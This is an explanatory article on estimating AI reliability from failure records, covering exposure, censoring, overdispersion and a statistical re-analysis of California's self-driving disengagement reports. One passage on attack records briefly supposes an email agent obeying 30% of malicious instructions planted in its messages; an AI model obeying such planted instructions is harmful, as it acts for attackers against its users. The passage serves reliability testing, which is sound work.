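# Failure records from deployed and attacked AI systems as evidence of reliability

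## What a failure record contains and what it can estimate

A failure record logs the times a system failed to do its job, with any notes on when, where and why. Nineteenth-century insurers were the first to use reliability theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such records, to set profitable premiums for ships and lives. Engineers later applied it to pumps, memory chips and software. Failure records for AI systems are recent and come from a few sources. Companies that test self-driving cars log when a human driver takes over. Researchers attack image classifiers and language models and count the attacks that work. Public databases collect reports of AI systems that did harm.

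Most people who consult a failure record want to know how often the system will fail in the future. To estimate this from a count of past failures, they have to convert the count into a rate and then judge whether that rate holds for the use they have in mind. Both steps require information that failure records often lack.

### Failure, envelope, evidence

*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the ability to do an intended job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers often express this ability as a probability. Reliability differs from accuracy because it covers a period of time. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, compares quality at the start of use to a snapshot and reliability to a motion picture.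 A benchmark score is also a snapshot. If a language model answers 95% of a benchmark's questions correctly, that score measures its performance on those questions on the day of the test. Someone who plans to run the model unattended for a month also needs to know how likely it is to run that long without failing under the conditions they will use it in.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) consider a reliability claim valid only when it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

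NIST leaves the definition of failure to the engineer and the customer. Some studies of self-driving cars count disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the self-driving mode, while others count errors in the software modules that detect and locate objects. A single drive could produce dozens of detection errors and no disengagements. Failure is harder to define for language models. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound, and count it as a success when the system notices that its reasoning lacks support and declines to answer. A grader who looked only at final answers would probably count the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

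The operating envelope specifies who will use the system, on what inputs, with which tools, and how much change or hostility it should withstand. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) treats the training data as part of the environment, so an object the system never met in training falls outside its intended conditions. That is reasonable as statistics, but it lets developers excuse almost any embarrassing failure, because almost all of them involve something a little unlike the training data. A developer who defines the envelope after seeing the failures can make any record look clean by placing those failures outside it.

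Evidence consists of tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and for AI systems it becomes outdated quickly. After a change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the documents that a system consults, evidence from the old configuration may no longer apply, so Pan and colleagues want engineers to retest whatever the change affects. If a company replaces its model every month, its failure record for the year combines the records of twelve systems.

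### What goes into the log

The form of the data limits what anyone can estimate from it. Four forms matter most for AI systems.

| Kind of data | What the log holds | Example | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | One outcome per trial | An agent completes a task or does not | Probability of failure per trial |
| Count | Number of failures in a run | Misclassified images in a batch | Failures per batch, or per unit of use |
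| Time to failure | How long each unit ran before it failed | Hours until a graphics processor dies | Chance of surviving a given time |
| Repeated events | The time of every failure of a unit that goes back into service | Disengagements of one test car | The failure rate, and whether it rises or falls |

Analysts can derive pass-or-fail results from failure times, but they can't recover the times from a count alone. AI software mostly produces repeated events, because a program usually keeps running after it makes a mistake. Analysts often model these events with a non-homogeneous Poisson process, in which the expected rate of events may change over time. Zheng and colleagues also list continuous scores, such as measures of classification accuracy, and degradation data, which track a gradual decline such as tyre wear. They had found no degradation data for AI by 2025. That probably reflects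 what people collect more than how AI behaves, since Hong and colleagues note that a model's performance can deteriorate after deployment as conditions change.

Observation usually stops before everything has failed, a problem called right-censoring. Suppose an engineer starts five copies of an agent and watches them for 100 hours. Two fail permanently, after 20 and 60 hours, and three are still running at the end. The engineer knows only that those three take more than 100 hours to fail. The average of the two known failure times is 40 hours, which is far too low, since most of the copies ran for more than twice that long. If the failure rate is constant, the best estimate of the mean time to failure is the total running time divided by the number of failures, which is (20 + 60 + 300) / 2, or 190 hours. A log that lists only failures would omit the three copies still running, which account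 for 300 of the 380 hours.

### From a count to a rate

Those running hours are one measure of exposure, the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, under stated conditions and a stated definition of failure. Without the exposure, a count mostly reflects how much people used the system. Hong and colleagues point out that a test car driven 200 miles a day will show more failures than the same car driven 20 miles a day. Pan and colleagues complain that records of AI failures rarely include exposure. They show that ranking the manufacturers in California's self-driving tests by raw counts gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

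Suitable units of exposure are miles for a car, calls to the algorithm for a classifier, and hours of work on tasks or calls to outside tools for an agent. The choice of unit can change whether a system appears to have become less reliable. If a new version of an agent does the same tasks in half the time and fails at just as many of them, its failure rate per hour doubles but its failure rate per task stays the same.

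Take an invented case. An agent runs for 1,000 hours and its log shows 10 failures. The estimated rate is 10 / 1,000, or 0.01 per hour, which is one failure every 100 hours on average. Chance alone could have made the count higher or lower. If failures arrive independently and at a constant rate λ, the number in T hours follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k failures is

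(λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!

The standard 95% interval contains the rates under which a count of 10 would not be too surprising. At its lower end, ten or more failures would turn up in only 2.5% of such runs. At its upper end, ten or fewer would turn up in only 2.5%. For r failures in T hours, the two ends are

lower = χ²(0.025; 2r) / 2T

upper = χ²(0.975; 2r + 2) / 2T

where χ²(q; d) is the value that a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability q. Here that gives 9.59 / 2,000 and 36.78 / 2,000, or 4.8 to 18.4 failures per 1,000 hours. The same answer comes out of the multipliers that NIST tabulates for the mean time between failures, 0.5438 and 2.0853, once one converts the times back into rates. So ten failures, which sounds like a fair amount of evidence, leave the true rate uncertain by a factor of almost four.

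Suppose that half the failures never reached the log. If somebody later finds the missing ten, the estimate rises to 20 per 1,000 hours, with an interval of 12.2 to 30.9. The new estimate lies outside the old interval. If nobody finds them, and the analyst knows only that each failure had an even chance of going unrecorded, both ends of the original interval double, to 9.6 and 36.8.

Collecting more of the same data makes this worse. If the agent runs for 10,000 hours and the log records 100 failures but misses another 100, an analyst unaware of the missing failures will again estimate 10 per 1,000 hours, now with an interval of 8.1 to 12.2. The true rate is still about 20. The interval has narrowed around the wrong rate because it accounts only for random variation.

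The failures missing from a record are seldom a random sample, because some failures are more likely than others to be reported. The resulting distortion is called reporting bias. If a shop's chatbot sometimes miscalculates refunds, customers who get too little will complain, and those who get too much will mostly keep quiet. The complaints file then understates the number of errors and gives the false impression that the bot errs in the shop's favour. No statistical formula can correct this from the file alone, so somebody has to check a sample of refunds whether or not anyone complained.

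Public reports of AI harm don't show how many systems are in service or how many failures, if any, go unreported. Zheng and colleagues therefore say that the AI Incident Database, a collection of such reports, can help explain what causes failures but can't be used to estimate the probability of one.

Even when the log is complete, the Poisson interval can be too narrow if failures cluster. If the 1,000 hours in the example were split into ten blocks of 100, the failures per block might be 0, 0, 5, 0, 1, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, perhaps because two software updates went wrong. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, which here is 1 per block, but these counts vary considerably more. Statisticians call this overdispersion. They measure it by squaring the gap between each count and its expected value, dividing by the expected value, adding up the results, and dividing the sum by the number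 of blocks less one. This gives 32 / 9, or about 3.6, where a true Poisson record would give something near 1. With only ten failures, the figure is rough. Pan and colleagues multiply their standard errors by the square root of this figure, which would make the error bars in the example nearly twice as wide. As they say, the correction rescales the variation without explaining it, so an engineer would still need to look for a cause, such as the two bad updates.

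### Who chooses the inputs

Even a complete log with a well-behaved interval gives a system's failure rate in only one stream of work. That rate depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs and situations that the system meets in actual use. A delivery robot might fail on 0.1% of its trips in clear weather and 10% in fog. In a town where one trip in a hundred is foggy, it would fail on about 0.2% of trips overall. In a town where one trip in five is foggy, the same robot would fail on about 2.1%, roughly ten times as often.

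The inputs in a field record come from ordinary use, so the record can estimate a failure rate for the operational profile that produced it, without any theory about how test conditions relate to real ones. Field records also include failures that no tester thought of, and if the failures are dated, they can show whether repairs are helping. But field records are slow and expensive to collect, and they contain few failures once a system becomes reliable. NIST calls this scarcity of failures the paradox of reliability analysis. The precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of units tested, so a trial in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail.

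Field records are also open to selection bias, which arises when the observed systems, users or situations are not representative of those of interest. For example, a company might first give its coding agent to volunteers among its own engineers. They know roughly what the agent can do and phrase their requests accordingly, so the failure rate is low. Even if the company logged every failure, that rate would not reliably predict how often the agent will fail for the public.

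In an attack record, an adversary or an experimenter chooses inputs to make the system fail. Hong and colleagues give the example of testing a face recognition system on identical twins. The error rate on twins is not a good estimate of the error rate at an airport gate, but the test is useful because it produces many failures quickly, under conditions the experimenter can repeat exactly. Attack records are therefore good for finding out how a system breaks, comparing two defences against the same attack, and checking whether a repair worked.

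A model in the same paper makes it clear what an attack record leaves out. Hong and colleagues suppose that troublesome events of several types reach a system over time: an unfamiliar object, a noisy sensor reading, an attack. Events of type j arrive at the rate λⱼ, and each has a probability pⱼ of causing a failure. The overall failure rate is the sum over all types,

λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₖpₖ

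An attack test estimates one of the p's. Suppose an email agent obeys 30% of the hidden malicious instructions that testers plant in its messages. If one real message in 10,000 carries such an instruction, the agent will fail in this way about three times in every 100,000 messages, and if one in 100 does, about 300 times. The test provides the 30% but doesn't measure how often such messages arrive, which requires observing real traffic. Even the 30% is reliable only to the extent that the testers' instructions resemble those that real attackers write.

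Hardware makers have long used accelerated tests to estimate how long a component will last in normal use. They run it hotter or at a higher voltage so that it fails sooner, then multiply the time to failure by a constant. According to NIST, the stress must cause the same failures as normal use, only faster, and each way of failing needs its own constant. Hong and colleagues regard an attack on an AI system as an accelerated test that applies stress through the input data. They say the key step is linking the results back to normal use, which requires further modelling.

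### SMART and DR-AIR

Much of the statistical work on these records comes from a group led from Virginia Tech. In 2021, Hong and colleagues set out a framework called SMART, for structure, metrics, analysis, reliability and test planning. It is more a sequence of steps than a theory. An analyst divides the system into hardware, software and their interactions, decides what to count, looks for causes, fits a model to the failures, and plans the next test. Hong and colleagues also observed that companies treat reliability data as proprietary, with California's self-driving records as an exception, and suggested building a public repository. Zheng and colleagues did so in 2025 with DR-AIR, a free online collection of cleaned datasets, each with a description of its variables and source. Its field records cover disengagements and collisions of test cars in California, as well as incident reports.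 It also includes failures provoked in the laboratory, from an image classifier under attack, a simulated car whose perception software received deliberate errors, and an experiment on classifiers trained with imbalanced data. It has nothing on language-model agents. Pan and colleagues think the existing statistical models would work for agents if logs paired each failure with the hours of work or number of tool calls and the version of the system that was running, but they know of no public repository that holds such logs.

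## Estimating reliability from California's self-driving disengagement reports

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has let companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat who can take control. Companies with a test permit had to report every disengagement, along with the miles each car drove in self-driving mode. Few other failure records for AI systems include how much the system was used, so statisticians turned to these reports to estimate a failure rate and see whether it was falling. In the year to November 2025, cars with test permits drove more than 9 million miles, according to California DMV (2026). The state has since stopped collecting the reports.

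### Four companies over two years

The most thorough analysis is *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021), which covers 1 December 2017 to 30 November 2019. Reports from this period give the exact date of each disengagement, while earlier ones gave only monthly totals. Of the 34 companies that reported disengagements in the period, the study uses four that tested extensively: Waymo (originally Google's self-driving project), Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. Together, their 482 cars disengaged 479 times.

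| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles (thousands) | Disengagements per thousand miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 | 12,100 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 | 8,300 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191 | 0.225 | 4,400 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98 | 0.593 | 1,700 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Zoox's rate was seven times Waymo's, but this ratio isn't a reliable measure of how their software compares, because the companies drove on different roads and relied on their own drivers to judge when to take over. The data don't include speed, type of road or model of car, so nobody can adjust for these.

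### From miles to an expected count

A single rate per company treats the two years as one block. To look for a trend, Hong and colleagues use a non-homogeneous Poisson process, with a rate that can change daily. For car i on day t, the model is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles. The baseline intensity λ₀(t) is the number of disengagements expected per thousand miles that day, which is the same for all of a company's cars. Multiplying the two gives the number of disengagements expected from that car that day. A Waymo car averaged about 1,750 miles in each month of use, or roughly 58 miles a day. If the baseline were 0.1 per thousand miles, such a car would have 0.0058 expected disengagements a day, or one every 172 days.

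The companies reported monthly mileage, so the study spreads each car's total evenly over the days of the month. It also assumes that a car driving twice as far will disengage twice as often. Zheng and colleagues, who host the cleaned data in the DR-AIR repository, point out that an analyst could instead enter mileage as an explanatory variable. The analyst would then estimate from the data how strongly disengagements depend on mileage.

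The next step is to find the baseline curve that best fits the record. For any candidate curve, one can work out how probable it makes the disengagements that actually happened. Cut each car's two years into tiny slices of length dt. A slice that contains a disengagement had a probability of λᵢ(t)dt of doing so. A slice without one had a probability of 1 − λᵢ(t)dt, which is almost exactly e^(−λᵢ(t)dt). Multiplying all the slices together, and dropping the dt terms because they are the same for every curve, gives the likelihood:

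L = (product of λᵢ(t) over all disengagements) × e^(−Λ)

where Λ is the total number of disengagements that the curve predicts for the whole fleet. The product is large if the curve is high on the days when cars disengaged. The exponential is small if the curve predicts too many disengagements overall. The best-fitting curve makes L as large as possible. Cars that never disengaged still affect the answer, because their miles add to Λ.

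If the baseline is a constant c, the log-likelihood is N log c − cM plus a term that doesn't depend on c, where N is the number of disengagements and M is the total mileage. This is largest when c = N/M, so the rates in the table are the model's estimates when the baseline doesn't change over time.

### Three growth curves and a check on them

The baseline could have any shape. The study uses three from software engineering, called reliability growth models. These models assume that programmers fix faults as they find them, so failures become rarer. Each formula below gives Λ₀(t), the number of disengagements expected by day t from a car that drives 1,000 miles every day. The parameters a, b and c differ between formulas. The slope of the curve on any day is the disengagement rate that day.

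| Curve | Formula for Λ₀(t) | Behaviour of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto | (1/a) log(1 + abt) | Starts at b and falls by the same proportion with each expected failure |
| Gompertz | a·c^(b^t) − a·c | Can rise before it falls |
| Weibull | a(1 − e^(−b·t^c)) | Falls throughout if c is 1 or less, otherwise rises and then falls |

Under the Musa-Okumoto curve, failures become rarer but their total grows without limit. Under the Gompertz and Weibull curves, the total levels off, as it would if the software contained a finite number of faults. Assuming a finite number suits a program whose faults don't return once corrected, but it is less clearly right for a driving system that its makers keep retraining and sending to new streets.

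The study therefore also fits a monotone spline, a weighted sum of smooth curves that each start at zero and never fall. As long as no weight is negative, the sum never falls either, so it can represent a running total of events. Otherwise the spline can bend to fit the data. If one of the three growth curves differs greatly from the spline, it probably has the wrong shape.

To judge whether a fitted curve is too far from the spline, Hong and colleagues put a 95% confidence band around the spline. They give each car a random weight, refit the spline, and repeat this many times to measure how much the spline varies. In simulations with fleets of 50 to 1,000 cars, the band's coverage was close to 95% only above 200 cars, and the band reliably excluded a badly wrong Gompertz curve only in large fleets. Only Cruise had more than 200 cars. For Zoox, which had 32, passing this check is therefore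 weak evidence that the curve is right.

They also compare the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is −2 times the log-likelihood plus 2 for each parameter. A lower AIC is better, but a difference of less than about 2 is little reason to prefer one model over another.

### The trend at each company

Cruise's record shows the clearest improvement. Of the three curves, the Gompertz fits it best, and the spline's AIC is only 1.3 lower. With the published parameter estimates, the fitted rate drops from 0.23 disengagements per thousand miles at the start to just under 0.05 at the end.

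For Waymo, the study reports a decline from near 0.1 to about 0.05, but the fitted curve, computed from the published estimates, starts at 0.076, rises to 0.094 after about eight months, and ends at 0.056. The Musa-Okumoto curve, which can only fall, fits almost exactly as well (AIC 2,769.8 against 2,769.7), so we can't tell from the data whether Waymo's rate rose during 2018. The spline's AIC is 13.5 lower than that of the best growth curve, so the rate fluctuated in ways that none of the three smooth curves can follow.

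Zoox's disengagement rate didn't improve. Its best fit is a Musa-Okumoto curve with an estimated rate of decline of zero, which gives a constant 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles (95% interval 0.459 to 0.767). This agrees with what the company reported at the time. In 2019 Zoox doubled its test driving to more than 60,000 miles, and its rate stayed at about one disengagement every 1,700 miles, according to Claims Journal (2020).

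Pony AI's apparent improvement is by far the largest, from about 10 disengagements per thousand miles to about 0.1. Most of it depends on the high starting rate, which came from a handful of events over very few miles. For the first 200 days, every disengagement came from two cars that drove only about 10 miles a day. At that pace, a car that disengages once in ten days has a rate of 10 per thousand miles.

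Pony AI's confidence band is very wide because the result depends heavily on the random weights that those two cars get. None of the three growth curves fits the running total of disengagements well, and the spline's AIC is 19 points lower than the best of theirs. Pony AI's cars probably did become more reliable, but it is nearly impossible to tell from this record how much, since nobody can say what the starting rate would have been if more cars had been driving.

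### Whether some cars were worse than others

The model gives all of a company's cars the same baseline. If a few had a bad sensor or a poor calibration, that would be wrong, and the error bars would be too narrow. To test for it, Hong and colleagues multiply each car's rate by its own factor uᵢ, which statisticians call a frailty:

λᵢ(t) = uᵢ × λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

The factors follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance φ. A car with a factor of 2 disengages twice as often per mile as the average car throughout the two years. If φ is zero, every car has a factor of 1. The test compares the likelihoods of the models with and without frailties.

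The estimated variance was only 0.02 for Zoox and 0.0001 or less for the other three companies. The p-values ranged from 0.84 to 0.997, where a value below 0.05 would normally count as evidence of a difference. Using one baseline per company was therefore reasonable.

However, the test could easily have missed moderate differences between cars because there were so few disengagements per car. Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two each over the two years, and Cruise's averaged one for every two cars. At Pony AI, the test also has trouble separating the effect of the car from the effect of the date. The model attributes the high rate in early 2018 to the date, but if those two cars did most of the early driving, a high rate in those cars would look the same in the data.

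### The 2026 re-analysis

Hong and colleagues concluded from their fits that self-driving cars as a whole were becoming more reliable, and other researchers have repeated this conclusion. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a review of methods for testing self-driving cars, gives falling disengagement trends as the main message of Hong and colleagues' paper. A simpler analysis of the same data supports their conclusion for two of the four companies.

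Pan and colleagues added up each company's disengagements and miles by month, and assumed that the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month. The expected count in month t is

e^(α + βt) × (miles driven that month)

where α sets the starting level and β is the trend. A β of −0.07 means that the rate falls by about 7% a month. They then measured the overdispersion of the monthly counts around this trend and widened the standard errors to match. The last column below is the 95% interval that their widened errors imply.

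| Company | Trend β | Dispersion factor | Widened standard error | Change in rate per month | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

The dispersion factor should be near 1 for a Poisson record, but it varies by chance. With 24 months of data, it would fall between about 0.5 and 1.7 in 95% of cases if the Poisson model were exactly right. Cruise's and Zoox's factors are well inside that range, and Waymo's is outside it. Pony AI's factor of 2.99 is harder to judge because the company averaged fewer than two disengagements a month, and a single disengagement in a month with almost no driving can inflate the factor.

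Cruise's improvement remains clear after the widening. Pony AI's does too, although it still depends on the same two cars. Zoox's rate is flat in both analyses.

For Waymo, the ordinary standard error of the trend is 0.011, so the estimate of −0.021 is 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With the widened error of 0.016, the estimate is only 1.3 standard errors below zero. Over two years, the interval for the trend runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of almost 30%. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor Waymo's rate and not reporting progress yet.

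The trend may look weak partly because the method assumes a constant percentage change, which can't fit a rate that rises for eight months and then falls, as the Gompertz curve suggests Waymo's did. The analysis also starts in December 2017, so it can hardly detect the improvement between the 2017 and 2018 reports, which was most of the total. The figures in Waymo (2019) give a rate of 0.18 disengagements per thousand miles for 2017 and 0.09 for 2018. Those rates come from roughly 63 and 109 disengagements, which is enough to rule out chance as the cause of the drop, even with wider errors. Subtracting the 2018 figures from the two-year totals gives a rate of about 0.076 for 2019.

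The same widening applies to Waymo's overall rate. Waymo reported 224 disengagements in 2,710 thousand miles, a rate of 0.083 per thousand miles with an ordinary standard error of √224 / 2,710, or 0.0055. The 95% interval is 0.072 to 0.093, or one disengagement every 10,700 to 13,900 miles. Multiplying the standard error by √2.03 widens the interval to 0.067–0.098, or one every 10,200 to 14,900 miles. The average rate is still fairly well known, but the trend is much harder to estimate because it depends on differences between months with about nine disengagements each.

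Waymo's counts can vary twice as much as they should even though the earlier study found hardly any difference between its cars, because the dispersion factor measures variation between months and the frailty test measures variation between cars. Suppose a company has 20 identical cars that drive the same distance each month. In March, a faulty map makes every car disengage twice, and nothing goes wrong in the other eleven months. Every car ends the year with two disengagements, so a frailty test detects no bad cars. The fleet's monthly counts are 40 in March and zero in every other month, so the dispersion factor is very large. If instead one car had a faulty camera all year and disengaged four times every month, the monthly counts would be steady and the frailty test would detect that car.

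The spline results are consistent with this. The spline beat the growth curves by a wide margin only for Waymo and Pony AI, which have high dispersion factors. It made almost no difference for Cruise and Zoox, whose dispersion is near 1. Both methods seem to have picked up the same ups and downs, which the spline treats as real changes in the rate and the re-analysis treats as noise around a steady trend. The spline's treatment makes sense for describing the fleet's history, but for forecasting it is safer to treat the ups and downs as noise, unless somebody knows what caused them and whether it will happen again. Pan and colleagues suggest clusters of bad months, changes in the fleet and changes of route as possible causes, but the reports don't contain enough detail to tell.

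### How well forecasts have held

A reliability growth model is most useful if it predicts failures that haven't happened yet. Merkel (2018) tested this in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, using earlier California reports that covered 1.4 million miles by Waymo since 2014 and 141,000 by Cruise since 2015. The reports didn't give the mileage at which each disengagement happened, so Merkel plotted each company's cumulative disengagements against its cumulative miles, month by month, and fitted curves by least squares.

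On the full data, the Musa-Okumoto curve missed the monthly totals by about 2.5 disengagements on average for both companies. The Gompertz curve missed by 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. Merkel then fitted the curves to the first two-thirds of the months and compared their forecasts with the rest. The fitting program failed to produce a plausible Gompertz curve. The Musa-Okumoto forecast was roughly right, but it predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, with wide confidence intervals. These results are somewhat less impressive than they look, because each running total includes all the earlier ones, so neighbouring points can't differ much. Merkel also warns that the companies were learning from simulations, private tracks and, in Waymo's case, roads in Arizona, none of which are counted in California's mileage.

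Xingyu Zhao and four colleagues ran a stricter test in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). They took 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months and, after each one, used eight growth models to predict the miles to the next. Because the data were monthly, they placed the disengagements at random within each month. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Adjusting each model for its own past errors removed most of the bias, and the adjusted models gave largely similar predictions, with a median distance to the next disengagement of 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If disengagements arrive at random, that corresponds to an average of about 10,100 to 11,500 miles. Waymo's reported average for 2018 was 11,017 miles, so the models estimated the current rate well.

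Hong and colleagues made no forecasts, but extending their curves past November 2019 gives decent estimates for 2020 and a poor one for Waymo in 2021. By the middle of the 2020 reporting year, Cruise's curve falls to 0.024 disengagements per thousand miles. According to The Robot Report, Cruise reported one per 28,520 miles for 2020, or 0.035 per thousand. Waymo's curve falls to about 0.04, and its actual rate was 0.033. By the middle of the 2021 reporting year, Waymo's curve falls to about 0.018, but its actual rate was 0.125, seven times as high.

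In 2021 Waymo raised its California test driving from 630,000 miles to 2.3 million and did much more of it in San Francisco. Its miles per disengagement fell from 29,900 to about 8,000. The research firm IDTechEx attributed the drop to the city's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians, but called this speculation. Waymo's curve couldn't have accounted for a change in where the cars drove. It implies that a car driving 1,000 miles every day would have disengaged about 60 times by November 2019 and would disengage only 26 more times, however long it drove. At the 2021 rate, the car would have disengaged 26 more times in seven months.

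When Waymo published its 2020 figures, it had already said that one year's disengagement rate couldn't predict real-world performance because its vehicles, software and test areas kept changing. Companies have an interest in playing down public comparisons, but the next year's data supported this claim.

Software updates can break a trend just as new roads can. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that a falling failure rate doesn't mean every update was an improvement. For safety, the most important prediction is the one for the version now on the road. If the latest update made the car much worse, a growth model will keep predicting good results until the next failure occurs earlier than expected. Zhao and colleagues consider these models useful for planning future road tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car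 is safe.

Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) split disengagements by cause in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, a later study of Waymo cars in San Francisco that entered service between April 2019 and November 2022. In the group that started between December 2020 and November 2021, disengagements due to software problems became more frequent at first, then dropped sharply after about six months. The standard model in their reliability software, a power law, fitted badly because it can only rise or only fall. They concluded that they couldn't use it to forecast.

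Disengagements due to perception errors, in which a camera, lidar or radar failed to detect objects accurately, showed no such improvement. Their rate per day levelled off after about 100 days, and their rate per mile rose, especially in cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles. A single rate for all disengagements would average these opposite trends. The reports don't include the software version each car was running, so Jäger and colleagues had to assume that all the cars in their software group ran the same version and received any updates at the same time.

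## Why California stopped collecting disengagement reports

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required companies to explain each disengagement in language that a non-technical person could understand, but didn't require them to choose from a list of causes. Researchers who wanted to split disengagements by cause, as Jäger and colleagues did, have therefore had to rely on what the companies wrote.

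### Sorting the explanations

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) sorted the disengagement reports for September 2014 to November 2016 by the part of the system at fault. Twelve companies had reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over 1,116,605 miles. The reports were scanned documents in many formats, so the researchers converted them to text and built a dictionary of phrases that indicated particular faults. A program then assigned each disengagement the fault whose keywords best matched its description. It classified "Software module froze" as a computing fault, and a note that the car hadn't detected the vehicle ahead as a recognition fault.

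The paper attributes 64% of all disengagements to machine learning, with about 44% due to perception and 20% to planning and control. Hardware and conventional software account for about a third. But the 64% seems to come from only a quarter of the disengagements. The published breakdown has no figures for Mercedes-Benz, Bosch or GM Cruise, which together reported 3,711 of them, and the paper excludes Tesla because 98% of its reports gave no usable cause. That leaves 1,431 disengagements from Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo. Multiplying each company's percentages by its count gives 921 machine-learning faults, which is 64% of 1,431.

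The result also depends on how the researchers defined their categories. They counted construction zones, cyclists and bad weather as perception problems because the car has to interpret its surroundings. They therefore classed Waymo's disengagements for "a recklessly behaving road user" as machine-learning faults, though another analyst could reasonably have blamed the road user.

Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) sorted the 2022 and 2023 disengagement reports by hand in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. This was feasible because the companies reused so much of their wording. The 8,216 disengagements in 2022 had only 238 distinct descriptions, and the 6,562 in 2023 had 304.

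| Cause | Share of 2022 reports | Share of 2023 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what other road users will do | 18.7% | 30.5% |
| Planning the car's own path | 30.0% | 9.0% |
| Perception | 20.6% | 12.0% |
| Hardware and software faults | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Controlling the vehicle | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| Locating the car on its map | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Causes outside the driving system | 1.7% | 0.7% |

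The share of disengagements attributed to planning fell from 30% to 9% in a year, but this is poor evidence that the industry got better at planning. Apple submitted 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, so the totals mostly reflect how one company ran its tests and described them. Khan and colleagues also mention that companies joined and left the programme, and that those that stayed changed how they described their disengagements.

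An earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarise had even less usable data. It started with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018. The researchers discarded about 147,000 from two companies because those companies' records gave the same note, "operator takeover", for every human takeover. Further exclusions left 5,731 disengagements, less than 4% of the total.

Short explanations can point an engineer to a problem, but they are a poor basis for estimating what share of failures has a given cause, because the companies with the most disengagements and the shortest explanations either dominate the estimate or are left out of it.

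### Disengagements and accidents

The number of disengagements per accident varied widely between companies, which suggests that disengagements did not measure danger in the same way at each one. Banerjee and colleagues found an average of 127 disengagements per accident, but Waymo had 18 and Cruise had 20. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch together reported 3,427 disengagements and no accidents. At Waymo's or Cruise's ratio, they would have had about 180 accidents. Differences in roads may explain part of this gap, but the companies were probably also counting different things. Bosch and Cruise, for example, labelled all of their disengagements as planned tests.

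A better check would test whether the individual cars that disengage most also crash most. The public files make this hard because, although companies reported mileage for each car, the DMV removed registration and vehicle identification numbers from some of the accident reports before publishing them. Readers of those reports could identify the company but not the car.

Because of this, Banerjee and colleagues estimated accident rates indirectly, by dividing the disengagement rate of each company's median car by the company's disengagements per accident. For Cruise, this gives one accident every 113 miles. Dividing Cruise's total miles by its total accidents, which doesn't require identifying individual cars, gives one every 715 miles (14 accidents in 10,015 miles).

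This affects the paper's best-known claim, that human drivers were 15 to 4,000 times less likely to have an accident per mile. The upper figure is for Cruise and would be about 700 using the company's totals. The lower figure is for Nissan and appears to be an arithmetic error, since the paper's own rates for Nissan and human drivers give a ratio of 153. The comparison was also uneven because the human rate covered only crashes on highways and freeways, while the companies had to report collisions on every kind of road.

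### Which takeovers counted

The California DMV and researchers disagree about what companies had to report. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of self-driving mode, including precautionary and routine ones, while Banerjee and colleagues say it covered technology failures and takeovers needed for safety.

The researchers are right, because section 227.50 counted a disengagement only if a failure of the technology was detected or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Switching to manual control at the end of a shift did not count. The officials may have been thinking of their own April 2025 proposal, which would have added any takeover the driver considered appropriate.

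The old wording left each company to decide what safe operation required. According to Khan and colleagues, every company had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver hadn't stepped in, and excluded cases in which nothing bad would have followed. This reading of the rule is defensible, but it made the count depend on the quality of Waymo's simulator. A company that reported every doubtful case would have a higher rate with the same software.

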